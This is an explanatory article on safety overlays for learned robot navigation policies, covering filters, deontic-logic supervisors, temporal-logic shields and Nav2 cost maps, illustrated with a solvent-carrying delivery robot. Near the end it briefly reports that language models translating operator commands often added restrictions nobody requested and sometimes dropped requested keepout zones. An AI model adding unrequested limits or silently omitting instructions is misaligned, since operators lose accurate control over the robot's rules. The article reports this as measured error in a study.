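# Adding safety constraints to a learned robot navigation policy without changing its baseline strategy

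## What a safety overlay is, and four senses of leaving the policy unchanged

A safety overlay is a separate layer of software that makes a robot follow a rule without altering the program that steers it. Here, that program is a learned navigation policy, a neural network trained to drive the robot to a goal. Operators add an overlay when the robot takes on work that its training did not cover. For example, carrying hazardous materials brings limits on where the robot may go and how fast.

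The baseline policy, which many papers call the nominal policy, is the policy before anyone adds a constraint. Operators generally want to keep its behaviour because they have tested it and rely on it, and overlay developers often promise to leave it unchanged. That promise can mean at least four things, and an overlay may satisfy one and not another.

### What the policy takes in and puts out

Many learned navigation policies run on camera images alone. *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* (Guerrier, Soma and colleagues, 2026) tests five of them on two real robots and describes their common design. The network receives the current image, a short history of earlier images and a picture of the goal. It returns a waypoint (a point a short way ahead) or a short series of waypoints, which other software turns into motion. Other policies take different inputs. The policy in *Less Is More*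 (2026) takes a single image and a goal position with a heading. The policy in *SAFTER* (2026), for a four-legged robot, takes lidar readings (distances measured by laser), the goal, the robot's measured velocity and its past commands. It sends a new command ten times a second to a separate walking controller.

Engineers produce such policies in two main ways, neither of which yields a rule that a safety officer could read or edit. In imitation learning, the network copies a driver. Guerrier and colleagues' five models learned from recordings of people steering robots by remote control, in datasets of tens of hours. Training adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, until its output is close, on average, to what the driver did. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, usually in a simulator, and training makes actions that earn reward more likely. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026)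 trained one navigation policy this way in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*. Their reward combined a bonus for arriving, a penalty for collisions, a small penalty for every time step and credit for progress towards the goal.

### Three rules for a drum of solvent

Consider a constructed example. A delivery robot works in a chemical store. Its policy learned from recorded drives with an empty robot, and the drivers habitually cut through the battery-charging area because that was the shortest way to the dispatch bay. The robot now has to carry drums of flammable solvent, and the site adds three rules:

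- Rule 1 (hard): when loaded, never enter the battery-charging area.
- Rule 2 (hard): when loaded, drive at no more than 0.5 m/s within 2 m of a person.
- Rule 3 (soft): when loaded, prefer the service corridor to the public one.

A hard constraint is a condition that the robot must never violate, however much that hinders the task. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) similarly describe safety as a requirement of safety-critical systems, not a feature to trade against performance. A soft constraint adds a penalty that the task can outweigh. If the site sets the penalty for using the public corridor at 20 seconds of travel time, the robot should take the service corridor whenever the detour adds less than that, and the public one otherwise.

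Some methods that look strict are soft by this definition. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) states the standard formula of safe reinforcement learning: maximise the expected reward while keeping the expected total violation below a budget. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy that takes the drum into the charging area once in a hundred runs complies with a budget of one entry per hundred runs, but it still breaks Rule 1.

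### Where an overlay can act

The earliest point is the map, which for Guerrier and colleagues' robots is made of linked photographs. A search over the links returns a chain of photographs to use as intermediate goals, and the policy drives the robot from one to the next. An overlay could delete the photographs taken inside the charging area so that the chain goes around it. The policy could still cut through the area between two photographs, so this alone does not guarantee that the robot obeys Rule 1. On a map with coordinates, the equivalent is a keepout zone, a region the robot may not enter.

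An overlay can also shorten the list of allowed actions. One simulated robot in Tayal and Nambi's experiments chooses among 20 discrete actions, six of which move its base, and an overlay could remove the forbidden ones before the policy chooses. If the policy outputs a continuous speed, the overlay narrows the allowed range instead. Tayal and Nambi's simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, can drive at any speed from 0 to 1 m/s. Rule 2 would halve that range whenever a person came within 2 m.

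A safety overlay can also act later in the loop, on the proposed path. *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) describes a demonstration on a real wheeled robot in which a camera-only model predicts waypoints and a separate lidar system checks them. If a waypoint is blocked, the lidar system tries points in the same direction at 75%, 50%, 25% and 10% of the distance before marking the waypoint infeasible.

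The last point is the final command, just before it reaches the motors. A safety filter is an overlay that checks each command there and replaces any that would break a hard constraint. Hsu and colleagues divide its work into monitoring and intervention, with a fallback controller (often plain braking) in reserve. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) lists the usual interventions: shift the command to an admissible one, modify it in some other way, or hand over to a certified backup controller. Many filters use a barrier function, a number computed from the robot's state that shows how close the robot is to breaking the constraint.

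A filter that acts this late can keep the drum out of the charging area, but it cannot find the robot another way to the dispatch bay. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that such a filter works from the current state only, has no model of the task and depends on the underlying controller for progress. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends two gates. One screens plans, so that a bad plan fails before the robot commits to it. The other corrects commands, because even a good plan can turn unsafe through drift or disturbance.

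### What can stay the same

By definition, every overlay leaves the policy with the **same weights**. An engineer can confirm this by comparing the two weight files, but the comparison doesn't show where the robot will go.

**Same command whenever the rule is already met.** Hsu and colleagues state that an ideal filter satisfies φ(x, u) = u whenever u keeps the robot inside the safe set, where u is the command that the policy proposes in state x and φ(x, u) is the command that the filter passes on. The safe set contains the states in which the rule holds and can be kept from then on. A robot just outside the charging area that is rolling towards it too fast to stop has not yet broken Rule 1 but has already left the safe set, so a correct filter must brake earlier. Yoo and colleagues' reference filter also returns a safe command unchanged, and otherwise makes the smallest correction that satisfies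 its constraints. Their camera-only filter, a neural network trained to imitate the reference filter, reproduces this property approximately.

**Same routes and visited states.** This sense compares where the robot went, how fast it moved, and what its sensors recorded over whole runs. *PC-Diffuser* (2026), a method for self-driving vehicles, preserves the planned path but not the speed, because it holds the steering at its planned value and lets the filter change only the acceleration. That would suit Rule 2, but it cannot satisfy Rule 1 and still complete a delivery whose planned path crosses the charging area, because following that path breaks the rule.

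**Same task success** means that the robot delivers as often as before, even if its routes change. A robot that obeys Rule 3 may take a different corridor on every run and still deliver every drum.

Keeping the policy's weights identical and never altering a safe command does not guarantee that the robot will take the same routes or succeed as often. Suppose the loaded robot approaches the door of the charging area at 0.9 m/s, with a policy that issues ten commands a second. The policy proposes a left turn through the door, as in its training drives, but the overlay sends the robot straight ahead instead. A tenth of a second later, the robot is 9 cm further on and still facing straight ahead, whereas in the baseline run it would have begun to turn. The policy computes its next command from a camera picture taken at this new position. After 20 such corrections, or two seconds, the robot has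 passed the door and is in a stretch of aisle that no training drive showed from this position and heading.

After this, the overlay may have nothing more to correct. It then passes every command through unchanged, but each command responds to a view that was not in the baseline run. The robot may reach the dispatch bay along the aisle, or it may get lost there and wander until time runs out, without coming near the door again. An engineer counting interventions would find two seconds' worth in either case.

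This difficulty is called distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which a policy is used and those it was trained on. It arises in imitation learning even without an overlay. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes how small errors accumulate and the robot drifts into states that the driver's demonstrations rarely or never included. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that low error on the recorded data does not guarantee success on the road, because each action affects the states that follow. An overlay is another source of distribution shift. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes this for robot arms, where external safety mechanisms alter actions in ways that the training data never included and can push the arm into unfamiliar states.

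It is hard to predict how much an unfamiliar state will harm a policy's performance. In Guerrier and colleagues' trials, the policy ViNT finished on average 3.5 m from the goal on a 28 m office loop and about 10 m from it on a 19 m route across a snowy car park, a setting well outside its training. GNM, the model ViNT builds on, did better in the snow, finishing on average 1.1 m from the goal there and 9.5 m from it in the office, though its office results varied widely.

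The same holds for overlays. In the drone experiments of *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026), one policy hit a wall without the layer but completed the route when the layer was added to the same weights. In another maze, a drone whose policy had trained without the layer stopped partway. Yoo and colleagues' simulations of a wheeled robot show both effects. When they added their reference filter to ViNT in a lobby scene, the share of runs without a collision rose from 70% to 96%. Successful runs rose only from 38% to 49%, while runs that timed out rose from 32% to 47%, so timeouts made up more than half of the gain in collision-free runs. With the reinforcement-learning policy in the same scene, success rose from 56% to 85% and timeouts only from 0% to 3%.

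Hsu and colleagues' review reports that, under an ideal filter, the robot can still reach the best performance that the rule allows. This result applies to the best policy that could be chosen with the filter in place, and a frozen policy trained without the filter is generally not that policy. The performance gap between the two is avoidable loss, which is separate from the loss that the rule imposes on even the best rule-abiding policy.

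### Why add a layer instead of retraining

The first reason is that rules change more often than policies. Rules 1 to 3 apply only when the robot is loaded, the charging area is elsewhere at the next site, and a drum of acid would need different limits from a drum of solvent. In a hypothetical household example from Kim and colleagues, a robot carries a hot pan past a child, and the layer widens the clearance from 0.3 m to 1.0 m because of the pan. With an overlay, this adjustment requires changing only one number.

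Inspection is another reason to keep the layer separate. Kim and colleagues want it to share no parameters or training objective with the policy, so that people can audit, test and update it separately and an error in the policy does not carry over into the check. A penalty during training provides no separate check. Yoo and colleagues' reinforcement-learning policy had a collision penalty in its reward and still collided in 44 of 100 simulated runs in an outdoor scene; with the reference filter, it collided in 5. *VLSA* (2025) also argues that reinforcement learning usually makes safety a soft objective, with no explicit mechanism to enforce a boundary once the robot is running.

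The policy may also be closed, or need a lot of computing time to train. Yoo and colleagues treated all their policies as black boxes and used the public version of ViNT unchanged. For a robot hand that turns objects, *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) reports that retraining the task policy took about 28 to 30 hours for most objects, while training a filter on top of it took about 4 hours. Tayal and Nambi's safety training took 64 GPU-hours for the TurtleBot and 400 for a household navigation task. Either amount is manageable for a single rule, but repeating the training, and the testing after it, for each site and each kind of load is a burden.

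There is still a serious case for building safety into training. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, treats safety as a core property of the system rather than an optional constraint added afterwards. A policy that has learned Rule 1 can choose another route at the start of the run, whereas a command filter can only block the robot at the door. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), SafeVLA combines task and safety in one training objective. Tayal and Nambi instead train for task reward in states that a learned estimate rates as safe, and for recovery in all other states; the finished policy runs with no overlay. In simulated TurtleBot navigation, it reached the goal without a violation in 54% of runs, compared with 34% for SafeVLA, 38% for a barrier-function method that Tayal and Nambi class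 among the runtime filters, and 30% for a policy with no safety training. On the household navigation task, the barrier-function method had the lowest violation cost, but only 24% of its runs were safe successes, compared with 45% for the policy with no safety training and 68% for Tayal and Nambi's. These results are strong evidence against careless filtering, though they all come from simulators. Tayal and Nambi's policy also fell short of a safe success in 46% of the TurtleBot runs, and they describe their safety claims as empirical, not formally guaranteed. That could be enough for a preference such as Rule 3, but for the charging area a site operator would still want a safety overlay between the policy and the wheels.

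## Writing a hazardous-materials rule that a robot can check

An overlay can enforce a rule only if software can check at every moment whether the robot is following it. But regulators write rules for people. *Application of the rules in this part*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires carriers of marked hazardous loads, their supervisors and their drivers to know and obey the driving and parking rules. A driver can judge what counts as a crowd or a short stop, but for a robot, either an engineer has to write these conditions beforehand or a language model has to draft them from an operator's instructions for the map.

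### From a regulation to conditions

The US rule on parking vehicles that carry explosives is short enough to analyse in full. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Parking*, they must not park on a public road or within 5 feet of its travelled part. They may park on private property only if the person in charge of the property knows what they contain and consents. They must also park at least 300 feet from bridges, tunnels, dwellings and places where people work or gather, except for brief periods when the operation requires it. J. J. Keller (2026), a compliance publisher, shows the same wording in May 2026.

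In guidance that J. J. Keller reproduces, "parked" means stopped for a purpose unrelated to driving, such as eating, fuelling or unloading. A speed sensor also reads zero in a traffic queue, so the software needs the reason for the stop as a separate input. Consent means that the person in charge has received notice of the material and has actively agreed, but the 300-foot distance still applies. Under the guidance, the length of "brief periods" depends on the operation, but the robot needs a limit in minutes.

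The parking rule doesn't cover speed, but OSHA's *Powered industrial trucks*, the US workplace rule for forklifts and similar vehicles, does. Drivers must observe the plant's speed limits, which a robot can use directly. They must also drive slowly enough to stop safely, which has to be turned into a formula. One workable version is that the clear floor ahead must be longer than the distance the robot travels before its brakes engage plus its braking distance, v²/2a for speed v and braking rate a. At 0.5 m/s and a braking rate of 0.5 m/s², the braking distance is 0.25 m.

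OSHA also limits where a truck may work according to its type. The eleven types differ in their power source and their safeguards against fire. Somebody must classify a location as hazardous or not before considering any truck for it. In a store that keeps hazardous liquids in sealed containers, an electric truck with extra protection against sparks may be enough. The decision depends partly on how much liquid could escape, how good the ventilation is and what record of fires and explosions the business has. A robot cannot sense these things, so a person has to make the decision, and the robot's map can then store it.

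The same questions apply to the three rules for the drum of solvent:

| Question | Parking rule for explosives | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the load? | Explosives of Division 1.1, 1.2 or 1.3 | Flammable solvent | Flammable solvent | Flammable solvent |
| Where? | Public roads, private property, near bridges, tunnels, dwellings and places where people gather | Battery-charging area | Anywhere on site | Public corridor |
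| How fast? | Parked | Any speed | Above 0.5 m/s | Any speed |
| How near? | 5 feet or 300 feet | Any entry | Within 2 m of a person | Any entry |
| Whose permission? | The person in charge, on private property | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Until when? | Brief periods, near buildings and people | Until unloading | Until unloading | Until unloading |

A robot can measure its speed, its position and its distance from a person. A camera may recognise a hazard label, but a drum of solvent and a drum of water can look alike. The load class should therefore come from the shipping record, for instance through a code that staff scan at loading. A newly emptied drum still holds vapour, so the site must also define "loaded". Permits and temporary closures have to come from a site database, with start and end times.

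The software also needs a default for missing records. If it assumes the robot is empty until a scan shows otherwise, one forgotten scan switches off all three rules. It is safer to apply Rules 1 and 2 unless the record confirms that the robot is empty.

### Why "never" is not enough

Some official prohibitions are absolute, such as OSHA's ban on all powered trucks in hazardous concentrations of hydrogen or acetylene. For metal dust, OSHA exempts one specially protected type of electric truck. On the road, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Motor carrier responsibility for routing* (2011) keeps many hazardous loads away from crowds, tunnels and narrow streets unless, among other exceptions, the carrier determines that there is no practicable alternative. The prohibition has the same wording in the January 2025 text on FindLaw. Checking the no-alternative exception requires comparing routes,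 so it belongs in a route planner, not a command filter. *Fires* (2007), also in the Code, allows a vehicle with hazardous materials to drive near an open fire only after the driver has made sure that it can pass without stopping. A robot would have to make that check first and record the result.

Suppose the chemical store has an emergency passage that is normally closed to robots. When the fire alarm sounds, a loaded robot may use the passage so that it does not block people leaving by the public corridor. If a fire crew is in the passage, the robot must stay out. OSHA similarly requires trucks to give way to vehicles in emergencies. The rules "never use the passage" and "the passage is open during an alarm" contradict each other, so the software needs a priority order for them.

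Defeasible deontic logic is built for this. It is a logic of duties and permissions in which new facts can overturn a conclusion. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use it to control a game-playing program, and in their notation, slightly simplified, the passage needs three lines:

- (a) ⇒ O(¬passage): normally, the robot must stay out of the passage.
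- (b) alarm ⇝ passage: an alarm blocks that duty.
- (c) alarm, crew ⇒ O(¬passage): if there is an alarm and a crew is in the passage, the robot must stay out. Line (c) has priority over line (b).

O stands for "it is obligatory that" and ¬ for "not". The double arrow marks a rule that holds unless something overrides it. The wavy arrow marks a defeater, which can stop another rule from imposing a duty but cannot impose one. A duty holds if some applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule against it is overridden by a stronger one. On an ordinary day only (a) applies, and the passage is closed. During an alarm, (b) blocks (a) and the robot may enter. Once the crew arrives, (c) overrides (b) and the passage is closed again.

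The logic also has strict rules, which nothing overrides. These would suit OSHA's ban on hydrogen atmospheres. Other rules connect concrete events to legal terms. For example, a site could specify that stopping in front of a fire door counts as blocking a fire aisle, which OSHA forbids.

Rule 1 also fails to cover a loaded robot that is already in the charging area, perhaps because it misjudged its position or because somebody loaded it there. "Never enter" can't be used to choose the robot's next move, since the robot will still be inside after any move it makes. A safety filter that falls back on braking would leave the solvent beside the chargers. The site therefore needs a second rule that a loaded robot in the charging area must leave by the shortest route. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning a duty that arises only when another duty has been broken.

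### A theorem prover in the control loop

Neufeld and colleagues' normative supervisor puts this logic between a trained policy and its actions. The policy comes from reinforcement learning and gives every action a score, its estimate of the total reward that will follow. The supervisor leaves those scores alone and works on the list of actions:

1. At each step, the agent sends the supervisor its current state and its possible actions.
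2. A translator turns the state into logical facts and adds the rules that connect actions to norms. If a scared ghost is within reach to the north, for example, going north counts as eating it.
3. A theorem prover called SPINdle works out which actions break a norm, and the supervisor removes them.
4. The policy picks the action with the highest score among those that remain.
5. If every action breaks a norm, the supervisor rates each one by the number of rules it complies with minus the number it violates. The policy chooses among the best, and the supervisor saves a report of the situation.

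When the policy's preferred action breaks no rules, the agent carries it out unchanged, just as a filter for continuous commands passes every safe one. The fifth step would need more work before it could be used for solvent, because it counts all violations equally, so failing to sound a horn would be as serious as entering the charging area.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man, in a 20 × 11 maze with 97 food pellets and two ghosts that moved at random. Pac-Man earned 10 points per pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point per time step and 500 if a ghost caught it. Eating a "power pellet" made the ghosts scared, and Pac-Man could then eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" rule forbade eating ghosts, and the "vegetarian" rule protected only the blue one. One policy, "safe", had learned to avoid ghosts altogether, while "hungry" had learned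 to hunt scared ones. Each row below covers 100 games.

| Policy and rule | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game (blue / orange) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, no supervisor | 88% | 1,189.4 | 0.02 / 0.03 |
| Hungry, no supervisor | 87% | 1,503.5 | 0.89 / 0.81 |
| Safe, vegan | 89% | 1,193.4 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Hungry, vegan | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Hungry, vegetarian | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 / 0.79 |
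| Hungry, vegetarian, with danger zones | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0.00 / 0.88 |

Without the supervisor, the hungry policy ate 170 ghosts in 100 games. Under the vegan rule it ate none, and its average score fell by about 292 points. Those ghosts had been worth 340 points a game, so the lost bonus is enough to explain the whole drop, with no sign of avoidable loss. The rise in wins from 87 to 92 could easily be chance. Seeing no violations in 100 games is also compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3% of games, and the saved reports showed that violations would occur fairly regularly, because Pac-Man sometimes gets trapped between two scared ghosts.

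The reports showed a subtler failure under the vegetarian rule, which could occur when Pac-Man and the blue ghost reached a power pellet at the same moment. The ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked the move, so the rule allowed it. A warehouse robot has the same problem when a person steps within 2 m after the check but before the movement. Neufeld and colleagues added a norm that kept Pac-Man away from four risky places in the maze when a ghost was near. In the next 100 games, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts, but it won seven fewer games and scored about 78 points less on average. The extra caution may have caused these drops, or they may be noise.

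### Temporal logic and the travelling merchant

Many safety engineers instead write rules in linear temporal logic, which uses operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to describe how a run may unfold. Software can use such a formula to build a shield, a component that lets an agent act freely as long as it does not break the formula. In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni asked how much of a system of norms this approach can capture.

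It has been proved that no operator in this temporal logic can represent an obligation. A formula and its negation never hold in the same run, but a run in which the robot stops complies with both "stopping is obligatory" and "stopping is not obligatory", because the second cannot be violated. A formula can still describe the runs that break no norm. For the duty to do p whenever q holds, that formula is G(q → p), or "always, if q then p".

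Writing such formulas by hand is laborious because every exception has to go into the condition. Neufeld and colleagues therefore automated the process. Their algorithm goes through every combination of labels that can describe a state, uses a theorem prover to check whether each one breaks a norm, and writes a formula that excludes the ones that do. It only has to run once, before training, but the number of combinations doubles with every label, so twenty labels give about a million combinations.

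They compared the resulting formulas with the normative supervisor in a small game. A merchant crosses a forest and earns rewards for gathering wood and ore and bringing them to market. Bandits attack in the dangerous areas. The merchant can fight them, give up its goods, or try to escape, but escape always fails in the version they used.

The first set of norms made the merchant protect the forest. Collecting wood counted as deforestation, but the merchant could take one piece if it had none. The formula and the supervisor led to the same route. When Neufeld and colleagues extended the norm to cutting down trees, the routes matched again, but the formula was too broad. It defined cutting as a change from "at a tree" to "at wood". If loose wood lay in the cell next to a tree, walking there would produce the same change, and the formula would forbid it. A warehouse rule against unloading solvent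 in the public corridor could go wrong in the same way. If the rule banned any change from loaded to unloaded there, it would also cover a firefighter taking the drum off the robot.

The second set of norms was harder to handle with temporal logic. The merchant had to avoid danger, but if it was in danger, it had to give its goods to the bandits. The only way out of its home area led through a dangerous place, so a formula that required full compliance kept it at home. Under a weaker formula that required only the handover, the best route went through both dangerous areas, although the merchant could have avoided the second. With the supervisor, the merchant gave up its goods where it could not avoid the bandits and went around the other dangerous area, as intended.

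This comparison is somewhat indirect. The shielding tool was still under development, so Neufeld and colleagues chose by hand the best routes the formulas allowed, on one map without any randomness. But their result about duties after a violation does not depend on the map. They prove that under full compliance the second duty is redundant, because it never comes into force. Under the weaker reading, the first duty generally drops out instead. They suggest that a richer temporal logic could express the weaker reading more naturally.

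The supervisor removes actions that would immediately break a norm, but it does not plan, so it can let an agent enter a place from which every exit is forbidden. It would also have trouble enforcing a duty to return a drum before the end of a shift, because no single action breaks that duty until it is too late to comply. Normative restraining bolts, a later technique, apply penalties during training so that the policy itself can learn to anticipate violations.

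### From game moves to routes

Both games offer a short list of actions, and the Pac-Man policy scores each one. The camera-based navigation policies that Guerrier and colleagues tested return a waypoint or a short path, so if an overlay rejects that output, there is no ranked list of alternatives to choose from.

Route choice is closer to the games. At a junction, the loaded robot can take the service corridor, the public corridor or the aisle past the charging area, and a supervisor can judge each option from the load record, the alarm, the permits and the closures. Exceptions and priorities carry over without change because the logic uses only facts about the situation. The duty to leave the charging area becomes a new goal, the nearest exit. A map also lets the supervisor look further ahead, since a route search can cover the whole path to the goal and avoid a corridor that ends at a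 closed door.

Rule 2 fits less well. Speed and distance vary continuously, and a person can appear between junctions, so another layer has to check the commands. The games are also weak evidence of how a learned navigation policy would handle a detour. Pac-Man's policy uses a few features of the game, such as Pac-Man's distance from a ghost, and these probably stay familiar wherever the supervisor sends it. A robot sent down an aisle it never used in training may receive camera images unlike those its policy learned from.

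### Legal rules in a robot planner

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) applied the same logic, previously used in games, to a simulated robot arm. The arm pushed a 9 cm cube across a 3 × 3 grid of cells, each about 13 cm wide, to the cell opposite its starting point. The arm had no learned policy to preserve. Instead, a planner built a tree of possible pushes. A learned model predicted the outcome of each push from camera images and the arm's joint readings, and a second network read the cube's position from the prediction.

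The laws resembled those of a site with a restricted area. The cube had to stay out of the centre cell. When a sign was yellow, the cube had to visit a check-in cell first. If it had stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turned green and the cube could enter. If it had already crossed the centre, the sign turned red and the cube had to stop. Another law required a cube that was in the centre illegally to leave for the nearest legal cell.

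Waldner and colleagues ran three versions of the planner, 400 times each. One ignored the laws. Another treated them as soft constraints and accepted a violation if it brought the cube at least 6.7 cm closer to the goal. The strict version discarded every push it predicted would be illegal.

| Treatment of the laws | Reached the goal | Obeyed the centre-cell law |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 99.8% | 11.3% |
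| Soft constraint | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Hard constraint | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The exception worked as intended. The strict planner moved the cube into the centre on 7.4% of possible occasions when the law closed it, and on 53.5% when the sign was green. Although the laws were meant to be hard constraints, the robot still broke them in about a third of its runs, mainly because of perception errors. When Waldner and colleagues gave the planner the cube's true position, it obeyed all the laws in 93% of runs, compared with 64.7% when it relied on the camera. Position errors averaged 3.1 cm, but one push in a hundred was off by 19 cm or more, which is wider than a cell. Adding a 4 cm safety margin around the cube raised compliance to 88.7%. More runs also reached the goal, because an illegal crossing turned the sign red and stopped the robot.

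Perception errors also triggered the duty to leave the centre. The strict planner received that order 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre. A false order could send a loaded robot on an unnecessary detour, or even towards the area it is supposed to avoid.

In a separate test, Waldner and colleagues interrupted each run midway by adding a law that sent the cube back to its starting cell and withdrawing any green permit. The cube was in the centre at that moment in 152 of 400 runs, usually because it had entered with a permit. Under the duty to leave, it was out by the next step in 114 of those 152 runs. Permits for a charging area will sometimes expire while a robot is inside, so a site that issues them needs such a duty from the start.

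Each legal decision took 16.6 ms, which would fit between the commands of a policy that issues ten a second, although the planner needed 12.5 seconds for every push. The software logged each decision with the rule and facts behind it, so Waldner and colleagues could tell perception errors from legal errors.

The last problem was ambiguous wording. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs under different readings of "in the centre cell". The strict planner complied in 65.5% of runs when any part of the cube counted at any point along its path, but in 97.8% when only the cube's midpoint counted, and only at rest. They recommend that each law come with the exact measure its drafters intended. For Rule 1, this could read: no part of the robot or its load may cross the marked edge of the charging area at any time, and the robot must keep a margin from that edge that covers its position error.

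## Soft constraints through route costs and steering corrections

Once a rule names an exact area, an engineer can draw it on the robot's map. Many route planners use a cost map, a grid in which each cell holds a number for how undesirable it is to drive there. The planner returns the route whose cells have the lowest total cost. To apply the rule, the engineer can raise the cost of the cells in the area, which discourages routes through it, or close those cells to all routes.

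Nav2, an open-source navigation package for mobile robots, supports both hard and soft constraints. Its *Navigating with Keepout Zones* explains that an engineer copies the map image, blackens the forbidden areas in an ordinary graphics editor and loads the result as a mask. Black cells become a keepout zone. Intermediate values mark areas that the robot may cross but should leave soon.

### What a surcharge promises

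Under Rule 3, the loaded robot should prefer the service corridor. Suppose the public corridor is 10 m long and the detour through the service corridor is 25 m. The site adds a penalty of w metres to every metre of public corridor, so crossing it counts as 10(1 + w) metres. The robot takes the public corridor if this is less than 25 m, which happens when w is below 1.5. With w = 2, the public corridor counts as 30 m, so the robot takes the service corridor.

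If pallets in the service corridor then lengthen the detour to 35 m, the robot carries the solvent through the public corridor again, because that crossing still counts as 30 m. The planner is working as designed. The surcharge makes the robot drive up to 20 m further to avoid the public corridor, but no more, however many people are in it. Closing the public corridor's cells would keep the robot out regardless of the detour's length, but if pallets blocked the service corridor completely, the planner would find no route and the drum would stay where it was.

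The software also limits how much cost can be added to a cell. Nav2's cost values run from 0 to 252 for floor that the robot may use, and 254 marks a closed cell. According to Nav2's source file *navfn.hpp*, the NavFn planner converts a cost value c into a route cost of 50 + 0.8c per cell. Open floor therefore has a route cost of 50, and w = 2 corresponds to a cost value of 125. The highest soft value, 252, gives a route cost of about 252, five times that of open floor. Entering 252 therefore does not effectively close the public corridor, though an operator may assume it does. It makes 10 m count as about 50 m, and the robot will still cross when the way round is longer than that.

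A per-metre penalty is also very small for a route that only cuts a corner, so a fixed penalty fits better if any entry, however short, is undesirable. Nav2 can plan on a grid or on a graph of junctions and connecting edges. On a graph, ROS's *Class PenaltyScorer* adjusts an edge's score by a set amount, and ROS's *Class DynamicEdgesScorer* rejects closed edges.

### From an operator's sentence to the cost map

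These numbers must be updated as aisles close and reopen. *Natural-Language to Nav2* (Chae, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for these updates, but not for driving the robot. An operator types an instruction, for example to go to waypoint 6 through Zone B without using Zone A. The model turns it into a structured policy, a record that lists destinations, closed zones, zone costs, distances to keep from people, time limits and exceptions for events such as a fire alarm. The model can choose only zones and waypoints already registered on the map, so it never has to invent coordinates. Fixed software checks then accept or reject the whole record, and three add-on layers write the accepted rules into the cost map.

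Where several layers assign a cost to the same cell, the highest one counts:

C(x) = max{C_sensor(x), C_keepout(x), C_soft(x), C_object(x)}

A low zone cost therefore cannot erase an obstacle that the lidar has found, and a fire alarm that reopens a passage lifts the rule but leaves detected obstacles in the costmap. But when two rules assign soft costs to the same cell, only the higher one counts, so a cell given 125 by one rule and 100 by another has a cost of 125. Nav2 also raises the costs around obstacles to keep the robot at a distance, and near a wall these costs can exceed the surcharge, which then has no effect. The calculation for w = 2 is therefore exact only where the floor would otherwise be free.

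Chae and colleagues tested the translation on 150 English commands, including direct orders, indirect hints and sentences with corrections. They compared a keyword parser with four small language models that ran on an ordinary workstation.

| Method | Correct policy accepted | Wrong policy accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword parser | 44 | 101 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 107 | 20 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 10 | 18 |
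| Qwen3-8B | 141 | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 142 | 3 | 5 |

The wrong policies matter more than the rejected ones, because a rejection leaves the previous mission in force and the operator can rephrase. Many of the 40 errors by language models added a restriction that nobody had requested. Six dropped a keepout zone or a person-avoidance rule that the operator had asked for. Even the best model once left out the closure of Zone C, although it got the transit zone, the zone cost and the distance from people right. The software checks cannot catch such an omission, because the remaining policy is consistent even though it no longer matches the instruction. A few contradictory commands got through for the same reason. The models detected between 45 and 100 of 100 contradictions, and the system as a whole blocked 96 to 100. In a store with solvent drums, an operator should see the closed zones on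 the map before the robot moves. Chae and colleagues suggest such a preview but have not tested one. They also wrote the commands, the prompt and the reference answers, so other operators' wording may produce more errors.

The driving experiments used only correct policies, so no robot ran a policy with translation errors. A simulated delivery robot drove through a warehouse of about 26 × 42 m, and a real TurtleBot3 drove through a maze. Each condition had ten runs. The first three tasks compared Nav2 with and without the policy. In the fourth, both robots had the policy, and a fire alarm opened a forbidden passage for one of them.

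| Task | Simulated warehouse | Real maze |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor that the operator knows to be blocked | 114.0 → 86.1 s | 62.2 → 40.4 s |
| Choice among closed or expensive aisles | 311.4 → 238.8 s | 55.8 → 43.0 s |
| Person detected on the way | 142.0 → 115.9 s | 42.1 → 32.2 s |
| Alarm opens a forbidden passage | 86.2 → 81.1 s | 46.3 → 26.6 s |

In the first task, the policy saved time because it told the robot about the blockage from the start, while the robot without the policy drove up to the blockage before turning back. This does not show that rules in general make robots faster. Rule 1 is different because the charging area is open floor and a convenient short cut. The fourth task, with its comparison reversed, comes closer to measuring how much the rule lengthens a trip. Forbidding an open passage made the trip 6% longer in the warehouse and 74% longer in the maze, where the only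 alternative was a long detour.

These results also come from a classical system, in which NavFn computes the route from the map and a conventional controller called DWB follows it. Neither component is learned, so there was no learned behaviour to distort. Chae and colleagues supplied their rules only to the global cost map, which NavFn uses to plan the whole route. DWB steers by a separate local map of the robot's surroundings, which did not contain the closed zones, so it can take the robot across the edge of the charging area when it swerves around a nearby pallet.

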